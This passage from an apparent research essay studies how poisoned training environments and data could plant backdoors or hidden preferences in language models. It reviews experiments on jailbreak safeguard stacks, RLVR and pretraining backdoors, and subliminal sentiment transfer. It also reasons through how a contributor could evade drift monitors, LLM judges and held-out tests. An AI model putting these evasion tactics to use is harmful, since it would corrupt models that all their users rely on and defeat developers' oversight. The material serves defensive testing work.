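For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between results on the same requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because when the researchers ran the attack twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty of the measurements.

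Much of the correlation arose because the model complies with some requests more readily than others. Controlling for this reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment can't show that similarities between them caused this. A developer who finds that two checks miss the same payloads should likewise ask whether those payloads are easy to teach.

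The researchers then ran the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. One filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the undefended model's responses. The correlation therefore isn't evidence that they share exactly the same blind spots. Two other safeguards blocked very few prompts.

Blocking many prompts doesn't prove that a safeguard works either. On a second model, Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the attack succeeded on almost the same prompts as it did without the probe, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Testers can catch both mistakes only by also running the same prompts without any safeguard.

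**The whole stack.** The guard model did nearly all the work on Vicuna. The main attack succeeded 74 percent of the time with no safeguard, 3 percent with the guard alone and 2.3 percent with all seven, a difference from the guard alone that is too small to mean much. The researchers therefore also attacked the other six together:

| Estimate for the six safeguards without the guard | Attack success |
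|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | About 14% |
| Requests on which all six separate attacks succeeded | 47% |
| Attack on the six together | 57% |
| Attack on the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

The six checks together protected better than any one of them, but much less well than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. None of the four pairs tested did better than the stronger check in that pair.

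Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47 and 57 percent to interactions between the safeguards. The safeguards did interact, since the full stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard refused alone. But some of the gap is probably due to luck in the attack. A request counts towards the 47 percent only if six separate searches all succeeded, whereas the attack on all six safeguards together had to succeed only once. Even with no safeguards, two runs that each succeed on 74 percent of requests, and whose successes have a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67 percent.

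The 3 percent success rate against the guard model depended on the attack. In a second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote the request. It typically tried 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 in the main attack, and did much worse against the other six safeguards, but it succeeded 19 percent of the time against the guard. The guard recognized the main attack's stock sentences as an attempted jailbreak, but the rewritten requests often looked innocent. Testing only the main attack would therefore have greatly overstated the protection provided by the guard, the most important safeguard.

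These results come from two small models released in 2023 and from attacks that use a single message, so the exact correlations probably won't apply to training environments. The method also works poorly on strong defenses, because a check that blocks nearly everything has too few misses to estimate a correlation.

### Checks that pull in different directions

Testing each check separately can also make a stack of checks look weaker than it is. Suppose a strong poison gets past the contributor's tests but triggers the drift monitor, while a weak one avoids the monitor but leaves a preference that disappears in later training. Each defense fails against one of the poisons, but together they stop both. Every check adds a constraint to the optimization problem set out earlier, and there may be few poisons, or none, that satisfy them all.

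*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports a conflict of this kind in image classifiers. The attacker adds altered images to the training data so that a small mark, such as a tiny picture of an apple, makes the classifier choose a particular class. The defender has a modest set of trusted images and two defenses. One checks a trained model for signs of a backdoor. The other, called repair, retrains the model on the trusted images in a way that disrupts learned behavior those images don't support.

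Adding more poison made the backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. They measured detection by how often the detector rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, the results for one simple attack were:

| Poisoned images | Backdoor success before repair | Detection |
|---|---|---|
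| 5 | 69% | 56% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% |

Lukas and Kerschbaum found that none of the existing data-poisoning attacks they tested both survived repair and escaped detection. Repair reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point when there were 10 poisoned images, and by nearly two when there were 2,000.

They also designed two adaptive attacks. The first split the mark into eight smaller ones, put one in each poisoned image, and used several at once after training. After repair, this backdoor still worked at least 35 percent of the time, but it remained easy to detect. In the second, the attacker controlled the whole training process and hid the backdoor in a small part of the network. This backdoor worked at least 75 percent of the time after repair, and detection was no better than 66 percent. A contributor of environments doesn't have that much control, so the first attack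 is the closer comparison, but a better design of this kind might have escaped both defenses.

The conflict arises because repair forces the attacker to make the backdoor robust. In the running example, later training on ordinary tasks may not force the contributor to do this. Those tasks accept either library, so even a moderate preference for library A could survive, much as clean benchmarks failed to remove the insecure habit in Roesner and Kohno's experiments. The developer could make the preference somewhat harder to preserve by training the finished model on tasks that reward balanced use of both libraries. The contributor would then need to instill a stronger preference, which would be more likely to trigger the drift monitor. But the developer would first have to suspect that library choice matters.

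Adding correctness tests creates no such conflict, because correct solutions that use library A pass them all.

### Measuring the checks together

Alotaibi and Ahmed's three measurements have counterparts for training environments:

| Question | What the developer's testers would do | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Can the same payloads get past different checks? | Build a separate poison against each check for each of several payloads | Which payloads the checks have trouble with, even if no single poison gets past them all |
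| Do the checks miss the same poisons? | Run every check on the same poisoned tasks and on the model trained on them | Whether one check catches what another misses |
| Can a poison get past the whole stack? | Build poisons against all the checks at once, with all of them running during training | How well the stack resists the attacks the testers tried |

Only the last measurement describes the situation the developer faces. The others help the developer explain the result and choose which checks to keep. Comparing the checks on the same poisons takes relatively little compute, because one training run can supply results for all of them.

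Each measurement also needs runs with no checks, to show whether the poison teaches the payload at all. If it doesn't, rejecting it shouldn't count as a success for the check. Repeating these runs with the same poison shows how much the model's preference for library A varies by chance, which helps the developer judge how much of the variation between checks is due to chance. The testers should also build poisons in more than one way, since the guard model's success against one attack was a poor guide to its success against the next.

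Testing the whole stack is especially important in training, because one check can change what another measures. Suppose 200 poisoned tasks would push drift to 1.4 times the alarm threshold, but the language-model judge rejects every attempt at 80 of them, so those 80 teach the model nothing. If drift is proportional to the number of tasks that still have an effect, it falls to 0.84 times the threshold, and the monitor raises no alarm. The model still learns some of the preference from the other 120 tasks. If each check were tested alone, the judge would catch 80 tasks and the monitor would detect the poison, but together they let a weaker version through.

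## What the attacker should be assumed to know

A contributor would have to know roughly how two checks work to use one to evade the other, for instance by relying on the judge's rejections to keep drift below the alarm threshold. Many real contributors know less than that, while the developer's own testers know everything about the checks. Developers should therefore report what the attackers in a test knew, because the same checks can look strong or weak depending on the attacker's knowledge.

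### Six things to know about a stack

Researchers often call an attacker "white-box" (knowing everything) or "black-box" (knowing little or nothing), but attackers can have many degrees of partial knowledge. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes between knowledge of the clean training data, of the model and how it learns, and of the test data.

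An attacker may also know some things about the checks but not others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) studies thieves who try to remove a watermark, a set of secret images that lets the owner recognize a stolen model. One thief knows only that the model has a watermark. Another knows the algorithm that produced the secret images but has never seen the images.

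For the developer's stack, six parts seem worth separating. The table gives the likeliest way for each kind of attacker to learn them:

| Part | Outside contributor | Vendor with acceptance criteria | Insider | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That checks exist | Assumes it | Reads it in the contract | Sees it at work | Finds it in almost any stolen file |
| Their design | Guesses from published methods and from rejections | Learns much of it from the criteria | Reads internal documents | Steals documents from the developer or a vendor |
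| Code and thresholds | Infers them roughly from what fails | May receive some checks to run before delivery | Opens the code, if permitted | Copies the code |
| Held-out items | Gets hints from each verdict | Gets more hints, or wrote some of the items | Opens the files, if permitted | Copies the files |
| Training algorithm | Reads papers | Reads papers and the buyer's technical requirements | Reads the training code | Copies the training code |
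| Model | Uses the public version | May get early access to adjust task difficulty | Uses unreleased versions | Needs the weights, which are probably better guarded |

A vendor can hardly meet acceptance criteria without knowing them, and there may be many vendors. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in one year. At $1 million a quarter per contract, $1 billion would pay for about 250 year-long contracts. Vendors may also work for competing developers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, one of the larger data vendors, hoped to win Chinese model developers as customers.

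A thief may therefore not need to break into the developer. On March 30, 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* names OpenAI and Anthropic among Mercor's customers and reports that Meta paused all work with the company. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the stolen data allegedly included source code and was on sale for $1 million, though it is unclear how much it revealed about the developers' methods.

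### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to the developer's checks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many people have to know how the checks work, including the engineers who run them and the vendors who have to satisfy them.
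2. Any of these people may reveal the design, or a thief may steal it, without the developer noticing.
3. A new design takes a long time to develop.
4. A stack that works only while its design is secret can therefore fail without warning and stay broken for months.

Testers should therefore give the attacker the design.

The first premise is strongest for the checks in a vendor's acceptance criteria, since a drift monitor that five engineers run internally is easier to keep secret. The second premise doesn't require anyone to be disloyal. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the detector, partly because much detection code is public and partly because they could infer the rest or break in. The third premise is only partly true here. An engineer can rewrite the judge's instructions in an hour, but someone has to think of counting imports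 before adding that check.

There is reason to assume full knowledge even if nothing leaks. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, while the reverse does not hold. A single test at full knowledge could therefore cover every case, but only if the testers use that knowledge well. Several image defenses survived fully informed attacks only because the attacks were badly designed.

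### A secret design and a secret key

Kerckhoffs allowed a cipher one secret, the key. Carlini and colleagues say that a secret in a machine-learning defense should generally be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. New random numbers for each query meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

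Some secrets that researchers call keys are hard to replace. The image defense in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a secret key before classifying it, and the defender has to retrain the model to change the key.

A keyed check against poisoning can use far fewer resources. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) begins with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one sample tend to be larger than those in another. Suppose honest data form a bell curve around zero, and an attacker submits only −15 and 15, equally often. Half of the poisoned values lie below almost all the honest ones and half above, so neither sample tends to be larger. With a million values in each sample, the test gave a p-value of 0.99, whereas a value near zero would have indicated a difference.

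The defense applies a secret random polynomial to both samples before the test. If the polynomial is x², for example, both −15 and 15 become 225, which is larger than nearly every squared honest value, so the test easily detects the difference. The defender chooses new polynomials each time, so a leaked one soon stops helping the attacker. In simulations with nine polynomials and 50 values per sample, the combined p-value stayed close to zero for poisoned data, and honest data seemed largely unaffected.

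Some polynomials, such as x³, don't help because they leave the two poisoned values on opposite sides. Cheng and colleagues also tried only this one form of poison, which fools the test without a key, so they did not show what an attacker who expected random polynomials could do. They warn that an attacker who can observe the model between training rounds may learn which poisoned samples got through.

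The developer in the running example could use a key in a similar way. Suppose engineers list 1,000 coding habits that a model might pick up, including its choice of date library, and measure 50 of them in each new model. If they always measure the same 50 and the contributor learns which, the contributor can choose any other habit and escape measurement. If they draw 50 at random for each model, the chance of measuring the choice of date library is 5 percent for one model and about 40 percent over ten. Even a contributor who knows the whole list then can't be sure that a habit on it will escape measurement, but habits missing from the list will never be measured.

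Held-out tasks only partly meet the conditions for a key. The developer can replace them, but doing so takes considerable effort. Drawing a fresh subset from a larger pool is easier, but a thief who copies the pool also gets every future subset. An attacker can also partly extract the tasks, because each verdict on a delivery reveals a little about them.

A key also protects only against attackers who need to know it. Held-out tasks can serve as a key, though an expensive one, against some payloads but not others. A contributor whose poison makes the model write faulty code needs to know which faults the held-out tests would catch, and keeping the tests secret makes that harder. A contributor who only wants the model to prefer library A can ignore the tests, because every correct solution passes whichever library it uses.

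The developer can change the drift monitor's threshold in seconds, but an attacker can guess it fairly well from the drift that ordinary training causes.

When part of a defense is a good key, testers can withhold it from the attacker and still let the attacker plan for it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows a detector's whole design except for a fixed string of secret bits, and who assigns a probability to each string the defender might have chosen. A tester could similarly write several sets of held-out tasks to the developer's specification and look for a poison that passes most of the sets.

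### The case for less informed attackers

Many practitioners doubt that real attackers know this much. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

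In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the easiest method that works and that defenders should concentrate on the likeliest threats. They consider defenses that stop only poorly informed attackers valuable because such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies similar reasoning to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't inspect these systems and aren't meant to query them, so resource-intensive defenses against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

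The objection may be even stronger for training environments. Not knowing the checks hurts a contributor far more than a phisher, because a phisher can try hundreds of pages while a contributor gets few attempts and slow feedback. Suppose the developer secretly counts imports. The count would catch almost any contributor who chose a strong preference for a library as the payload without knowing about the check, but hardly anyone who knew. A developer who tested only against fully informed attackers would judge the count worthless and might drop a check that works against most real attackers.

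There are good replies to parts of this argument. The evidence comes mostly from attacks that somebody noticed. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector classified with low confidence, so they could not include a page it confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." A successful environment poison would be even harder to notice, since it might look like an ordinary preference.

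An attacker can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how one could make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. The contributor in the running example needs to know even less, only that every check except the drift monitor tests for correctness. Design details like this are among the easier things to learn or guess.

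Phishing involves large numbers of attacks, so the typical attacker matters most. A developer who buys training environments has more reason to worry about one determined attacker, because a single success could affect every user of the model.

Still, Apruzzese and colleagues are right that secrecy can be useful. A developer can keep the import count secret and also test what would happen if it leaked. The testers already have access to the code, so giving them full knowledge takes almost no extra work.

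### Who moves last

What each side can know also depends on who acts last, because that side can respond to everything the other has done. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, proposes an order for such tests. The main concern is secret loyalty, in which an attacker trains a model to serve someone's interests covertly. The procedure has four stages:

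1. The defenders set up the best available data filters and audits of the trained model, then freeze them.
2. The attackers look for the most harmful poison that gets through. They receive more access step by step until they succeed. They may insert large amounts of data at any point in training, try poisons repeatedly against the frozen defenses, and look inside the half-trained model.
3. The researchers freeze the successful attack, and the defenders look for an answer.
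4. If the defenders reliably find one, it becomes part of the standard defense and the attackers start again. If they don't, they receive extra advantages, such as secrecy about their filters or records of where the data came from.

Widening the attackers' access gradually helps show what they needed to succeed. If they fail with unlimited data but succeed once they can try poisons against the filter, access to the filter made the difference. The third stage needs more caution because a defense built to stop a frozen attack hasn't faced an adaptive one until the attackers have had another turn, as the procedure requires.

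Forethought also suggests that companies keep some audit details confidential even internally if attackers gain a great deal by practicing against the audits. It asks researchers to provide evidence that such measures are necessary and that they help. This seems a sensible exception to Kerckhoffs's principle, provided companies don't count on the details staying secret. However, confidentiality means fewer colleagues can find mistakes in the audits.

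A contributor who sells environments to a developer can study the existing checks before delivering the 200 tasks, but can't revise the tasks afterwards. If the developer keeps the tasks and applies a new check a year later, the contributor may have tried to anticipate that check but could not have tested a poison against it.

### When the defender knows the attack

In most tests, the attacker knows the defense. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reversed this in *Phantom Transfer* and told the defender exactly how they had made the poison, which was meant to make a model like Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

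They instructed a "teacher" model to love one of these targets and to answer 52,000 general prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns linked to the target. They had GPT-5.1-mini, a language model, rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any in which it found even a trace of the sentiment. The answers they kept looked like ordinary short answers, such as a temperature conversion or a definition of a software term.

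Researchers fine-tuned other models to imitate a teacher model's answers, then asked each one 50 variants of "Name your favourite" plus a category such as religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the attacker's target. Most models trained on poisoned answers named it often, even when the teacher came from a different company. In these main experiments, every poisoned training set came entirely from the poisoned teacher.

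Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses that act on the data. One of these, removing 10 percent of the samples at random, was only a control. The others were:

- two versions of a filter for unusual word frequencies, one of which used a clean copy of the dataset for comparison;
- two versions of a language-model judge, one of which knew the target, the method and the teacher model;
- a model that paraphrased every answer;
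- four methods that look for unusual samples in a numerical representation of the text;
- a classifier trained on actual poisoned samples for the same four targets.

The informed judge removed only 1.4 to 5.8 percent of the poisoned samples from one teacher. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on what was left of that teacher's data:

| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Trained classifier |
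|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal. That description fits the judge better than paraphrasing, which more than halved the effect for three of the four targets on this model. Paraphrasing helped less on the larger GPT-4.1, and no defense worked consistently.

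Informed judges with similar briefings on four other attacks removed every poisoned sample. In this case, however, the attackers had already filtered the data with the same language model and a similar explanation, so the judge was looking for traces they had removed. Paraphrasing did better, perhaps partly because the attackers had not prepared for it in the same way.

Audits of the trained models gave mixed results. Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" raised suspicion in every test of models with the simple pro-Reagan payload, but also in 30 percent of tests of the clean model. The researchers also made a backdoored version that favored Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions worked substantially less well on this version,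 as did supplying the first words of the model's answer.

Draganov and colleagues ran these experiments with supervised fine-tuning and did not test reinforcement learning. Their success rates do not carry over to RLVR, because the poison was in the wording of another model's answers, which a model in RLVR does not imitate.

The contributor in the running example depends more on keeping the payload secret. If the developer knew that the payload was a preference for library A, they could detect it with a single comparison of imports on clean tasks. For the contributor, the payload works much like a key, because they can easily switch to another habit, and the developer may find it hard to work out which habit to measure from the 200 tasks alone.

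### Measuring what secrecy buys

A developer can test several levels of attacker knowledge and report the results for each. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) recommends at least two, one in which the attacker knows everything and one in which the attacker knows the whole process but not the trained parameters. Testers could start with an attacker who knows almost nothing about the developer's stack, then reveal one part of it at a time.

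The table uses invented numbers to show what such a test might find. At each level, the testers look for the poison that produces the strongest preference for library A without triggering any of the four checks, and they average that preference over several training runs. Without poison, the model picks A half the time.

| What the testers know | Strongest preference for A that passes |
|---|---|
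| Only that checks exist | 53% |
| Also the design of the checks | 64% |
| Also their code and thresholds | 70% |
| Also the held-out tasks | 70% |
| Also the training algorithm and the model | 76% |

The gap between two levels measures how much the developer gains by keeping secret the part that separates them. Here, keeping the design secret lowers the preference by 11 points, and keeping the code and thresholds secret lowers it by another 6. Keeping the held-out tasks secret doesn't help against this payload but could help a lot against one that causes errors, so the developer needs a table like this for more than one payload. The gaps also depend on the order in which the testers receive the parts.

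If the developer can tolerate a preference of up to 65 percent, the stack is good enough against an attacker who knows only the design, but not against one who also has the code. The developer could reasonably accept that risk with outside contributors, but less easily with a vendor who receives copies of the checks. An insider may know enough to reach 76 percent.

The comparison is fair only if the testers make the same effort at every level. People can't forget code they have read, so the developer needs a separate team for each level or has to start with the least informed one. A better-informed team can always reuse a poison that worked for a less informed one, so the figures should never fall from one row of the table to the next. If a figure does fall, the better-informed team searched badly, and the developer should use the highest figure found so far.

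When circumstances change, the developer also has to update how much it assumes the attacker knows. After a theft like the one at Mercor, a developer who had relied on the 64 percent figure should assume 70 percent or more until the investigation shows what the thieves took.

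## What the attacker should be assumed to spend

An attacker who knows every check still needs resources to use that knowledge. Researchers often call an attacker "strong" without saying which resources they mean. A contributor with 2,000 tasks and one chance to deliver them has different strengths from a vendor with 20 tasks and a private copy of the checks, and a defense might stop only one of them. For poisoned environments, five budgets seem worth separating. The amounts of computing and labor in the table are invented.

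| Budget | How to measure it | Contributor in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | Their number and their share of the training set | 200 tasks, or 2 percent |
| Access | What the attacker can see or change | Writes the task statements, starting files and tests |
| Submissions | How often the developer's checks judge a delivery | About once a quarter |
| Computing | Trial training runs | A few dozen runs of a small model |
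| Skilled labor | Weeks of expert work | One person for three months |

The number of tasks and the attacker's access limit which poisons are possible. Submissions, computing and labor determine how good a poison the attacker finds within those limits. The developer's testers should therefore keep to the contributor's limits on tasks and access, since testing with 2,000 poisoned tasks, for example, would mean studying a different attack. They can be generous with the rest, because even ten times the computing only lets them study the same attack more thoroughly.

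### A backdoor from 200 samples

The experiment closest to the contributor's budget is the RLVR backdoor of Guo and colleagues. They added 200 poisoned samples to a training set of 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding problems, so 1.5 to 2.4 percent of the samples were poisoned. The payload made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The verifier still checked only the answers to the problems, but the poisoned samples tied these problems to harmful requests, so a model that refused also lost its reward.

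The attacker in this study doesn't know which model the developer will train. The researchers therefore used several Llama 3 models as substitutes, ran them repeatedly on a pool of candidate samples, and kept the 200 on which success varied most between attempts. GRPO updates the model only from samples with mixed results, so these were the most likely to affect training. Without this selection, the backdoor's success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 65 to 48 percent.

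The table shows the results for five models trained on math problems. A harmful request counts as a success for the attacker if the model complied at least once in eight attempts. The safety score comes from ordinary safety tests without the trigger, and higher is better.

| Model | Success with trigger, clean training | Success with trigger, poisoned training | Safety score, clean training | Safety score, poisoned training |
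|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 22.6 | 22.1 |

The samples transferred well to the five models, four of which came from different families than the substitutes. The developer would hardly have noticed the poisoning from the safety tests, because it lowered the score by at most 0.6 points.

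Supervised fine-tuning on 50 poisoned samples planted a backdoor about as reliable as the one planted by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on 200. But the RLVR backdoor generalized better, succeeding on 82 percent of harmful tasks unlike those in training, compared with 39 percent for fine-tuning on 200 samples.

Guo and colleagues tested four defenses that act after training. Two add text to the prompt, one compares the model's output with another model's as it writes, and one briefly retrains the model on 100 clean samples. On the smallest Qwen model, they reduced the backdoor's success rate from about 69 percent to between 56 and 62 percent. The researchers did not test a data filter, a held-out check or a drift monitor. They acknowledge that their trigger needs lengthy instructions, which makes it easier to detect, and someone who read the 200 poisoned samples would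 probably notice the instructions. The experiment shows that 200 poisoned samples can be enough to change a model, but not whether they would get past several checks used together.

### What an attacker can do with little access

Two studies of conventional reinforcement learning, in which agents play games or control robots, found that attackers need less access than earlier work had assumed, but neither study involved a language model.

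The attacker in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* controls the simulator but can't see or change the rewards. The attacker occasionally adds a trigger to what the agent sees. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, the simulator runs normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions score badly in almost any task, so training on the developer's own reward function teaches the agent to obey the trigger.

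With the trigger in 1 percent of training time steps, agents in three simulated robot tasks took the attacker's action 92 to 99 percent of the time when they saw the trigger. In four Atari games, poisoning 0.3 percent of steps was enough for the attack to succeed at least 97 percent of the time. The poisoned agents still did their ordinary tasks about as well as unpoisoned ones.

These smaller poison shares aren't comparable to the contributor's 2 percent. The attacker's simulator runs at every step of training and can punish the agent whenever it disobeys, while the contributor has no influence over the other 9,800 tasks.

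The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) has even less access. It supplies an opponent that the learner practices against and that can only make legal moves. The opponent occasionally does nothing for four moves in a row, which is the trigger. If the learner responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, which raises the learner's reward.

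The paper's headline success rate, above 90 percent with 3 percent of the training experience corrupted, was the best of twelve results. The trigger worked between 31 and 91 percent of the time, depending on the game, the training algorithm and the type of network. It worked best on networks with a longer memory, and in games such as boxing, where each player has to react closely to the other. In the boxing setting with the 91 percent result, an older attack in which the attacker directly builds the learner's policy reached 94 percent, so the extra access made little difference there.

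### Count or share

An attacker's budget of poisoned tasks can be measured as a count or as a share of the training set, and the two measures lead to different predictions as the set grows. Suppose 200 poisoned tasks are enough in a set of 10,000. In a set of 100,000, the attacker would still need only 200 if the count matters, but 2,000 if the share does.

The largest experiment on this question supports measuring the attack by the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size,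 even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Guo and colleagues likewise report that the same number of poisoned samples worked about equally well in RLVR training sets of different sizes.

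In the Phantom Transfer experiments, however, the share of poisoned data mattered. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 changed a model's stated favorites about as much as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, which is also 40%.

One possible explanation is that clean data counteract only some payloads. A backdoor's trigger never appears in the clean data, so they do little to counteract the backdoor. The preferences in Phantom Transfer had no trigger, so each clean answer may have pulled the model back towards its ordinary behavior. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments differed in other ways. Souly and colleagues tried only simple backdoors. When they continued training one model on clean text alone, its backdoor slowly weakened, and they did not check whether backdoors planted this early survive the later stages of training.

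The preference for library A resembles both cases. It has no trigger, but the clean tasks don't oppose it either. The developer's testers could settle the question for their own payload with three sets of training runs:

| Poisoned tasks | All tasks | Share | Preference if the count matters | Preference if the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | 2% | Starting point | Starting point |
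| 200 | 20,000 | 1% | Unchanged | Weaker |
| 400 | 20,000 | 2% | Stronger | Unchanged |

Testers should spread the poisoned tasks through training the same way in every test. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more samples when many of them fell in the same training step, perhaps because the model then had fewer steps in which to learn the behavior.

The defense also depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the share of poisoned tasks or by their number. Buying more clean tasks lowers the share but not the number, so it helps only if the share matters. If the number matters, a developer who expands the training set by buying from more outsiders only gives attackers more chances to add poisoned tasks.

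### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small chance of success grows quickly when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 percent, the chance grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
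| 300 | 95% |

A contributor who delivers once a quarter would need 25 years to make 100 attempts. But a vendor with a copy of some of the checks can try 100 versions against them in private, perhaps in a single day, and the developer never hears about the failures. The developer should therefore count every run of a check that the attacker can make, including private ones.

Attempts are rarely independent. If 100 versions of a poison all rely on the same trick, a check that catches one will probably catch the others, and the true chance that at least one gets through is well below 63 percent. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

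The same arithmetic applies to published results. Guo and colleagues' figure of 67 percent for Qwen2.5-7B allows eight attempts per request. If all requests were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that complied on only 13 percent of attempts would produce that figure. Both numbers could be correct, but they would give readers very different impressions of the backdoor.

A developer can also make failure costly. Suppose that after each failed delivery there is a probability *q* that the developer drops the contributor for good. Even with unlimited time, the contributor's chance of ever succeeding is then

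p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If *p* is 1 percent and *q* is 10 percent, this is about 9 percent. The calculation assumes that the contributor can't come back under another name.

### Realistic limits and unlimited computing

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has as much computing power as needed. This makes sense in a security test because nobody knows how much a future attacker will use, and computing tends to get cheaper. A defense that survives a search with unlimited computing power should also survive a search for the same kind of attack with less computing power.

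Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that assuming an attacker has unrealistic resources can mislead researchers. They studied federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model. Each phone calculates an update from its own data, and a server averages the updates. Earlier studies typically assumed the attacker controlled 20 to 50 percent of participants. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25 percent would be 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost over $6 billion.

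They consider two limits more realistic. An attacker who only plants bad data on phones might reach 0.1 percent of them. An attacker who breaks into the phones and rewrites the updates might reach 0.01 percent, and would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. They point out that people with these skills could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

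The attacks they tested aimed to make the shared model less accurate for everyone. When the server simply averaged the updates, with no defense, the model's accuracy on three datasets was:

| Dataset | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of phones | Rewritten updates from 0.01% of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

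Shejwalkar and colleagues call simple averaging highly robust based on these results. That seems fair for bad data, but less so for rewritten updates, which reduced accuracy by up to ten points. The comparison also shows how much access can matter, since the attacker with full control had a tenth as many phones but did more damage on every dataset. Once the server used existing defenses, even attackers with 1 percent of the phones usually reduced accuracy by less than one point.

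The study covers only attacks on overall accuracy. Backdoors and narrow preferences leave most behavior unchanged, so an attacker may be able to plant them on a smaller budget. The study's limits also concern phones and engineers more than computing, so its findings conflict less with those of Nasr and colleagues than they first appear to.

For poisoned environments, realistic limits on tasks and access make sense because the developer decides how many tasks to buy from one source and which files that source may write. The developer does not control a contributor's computers.

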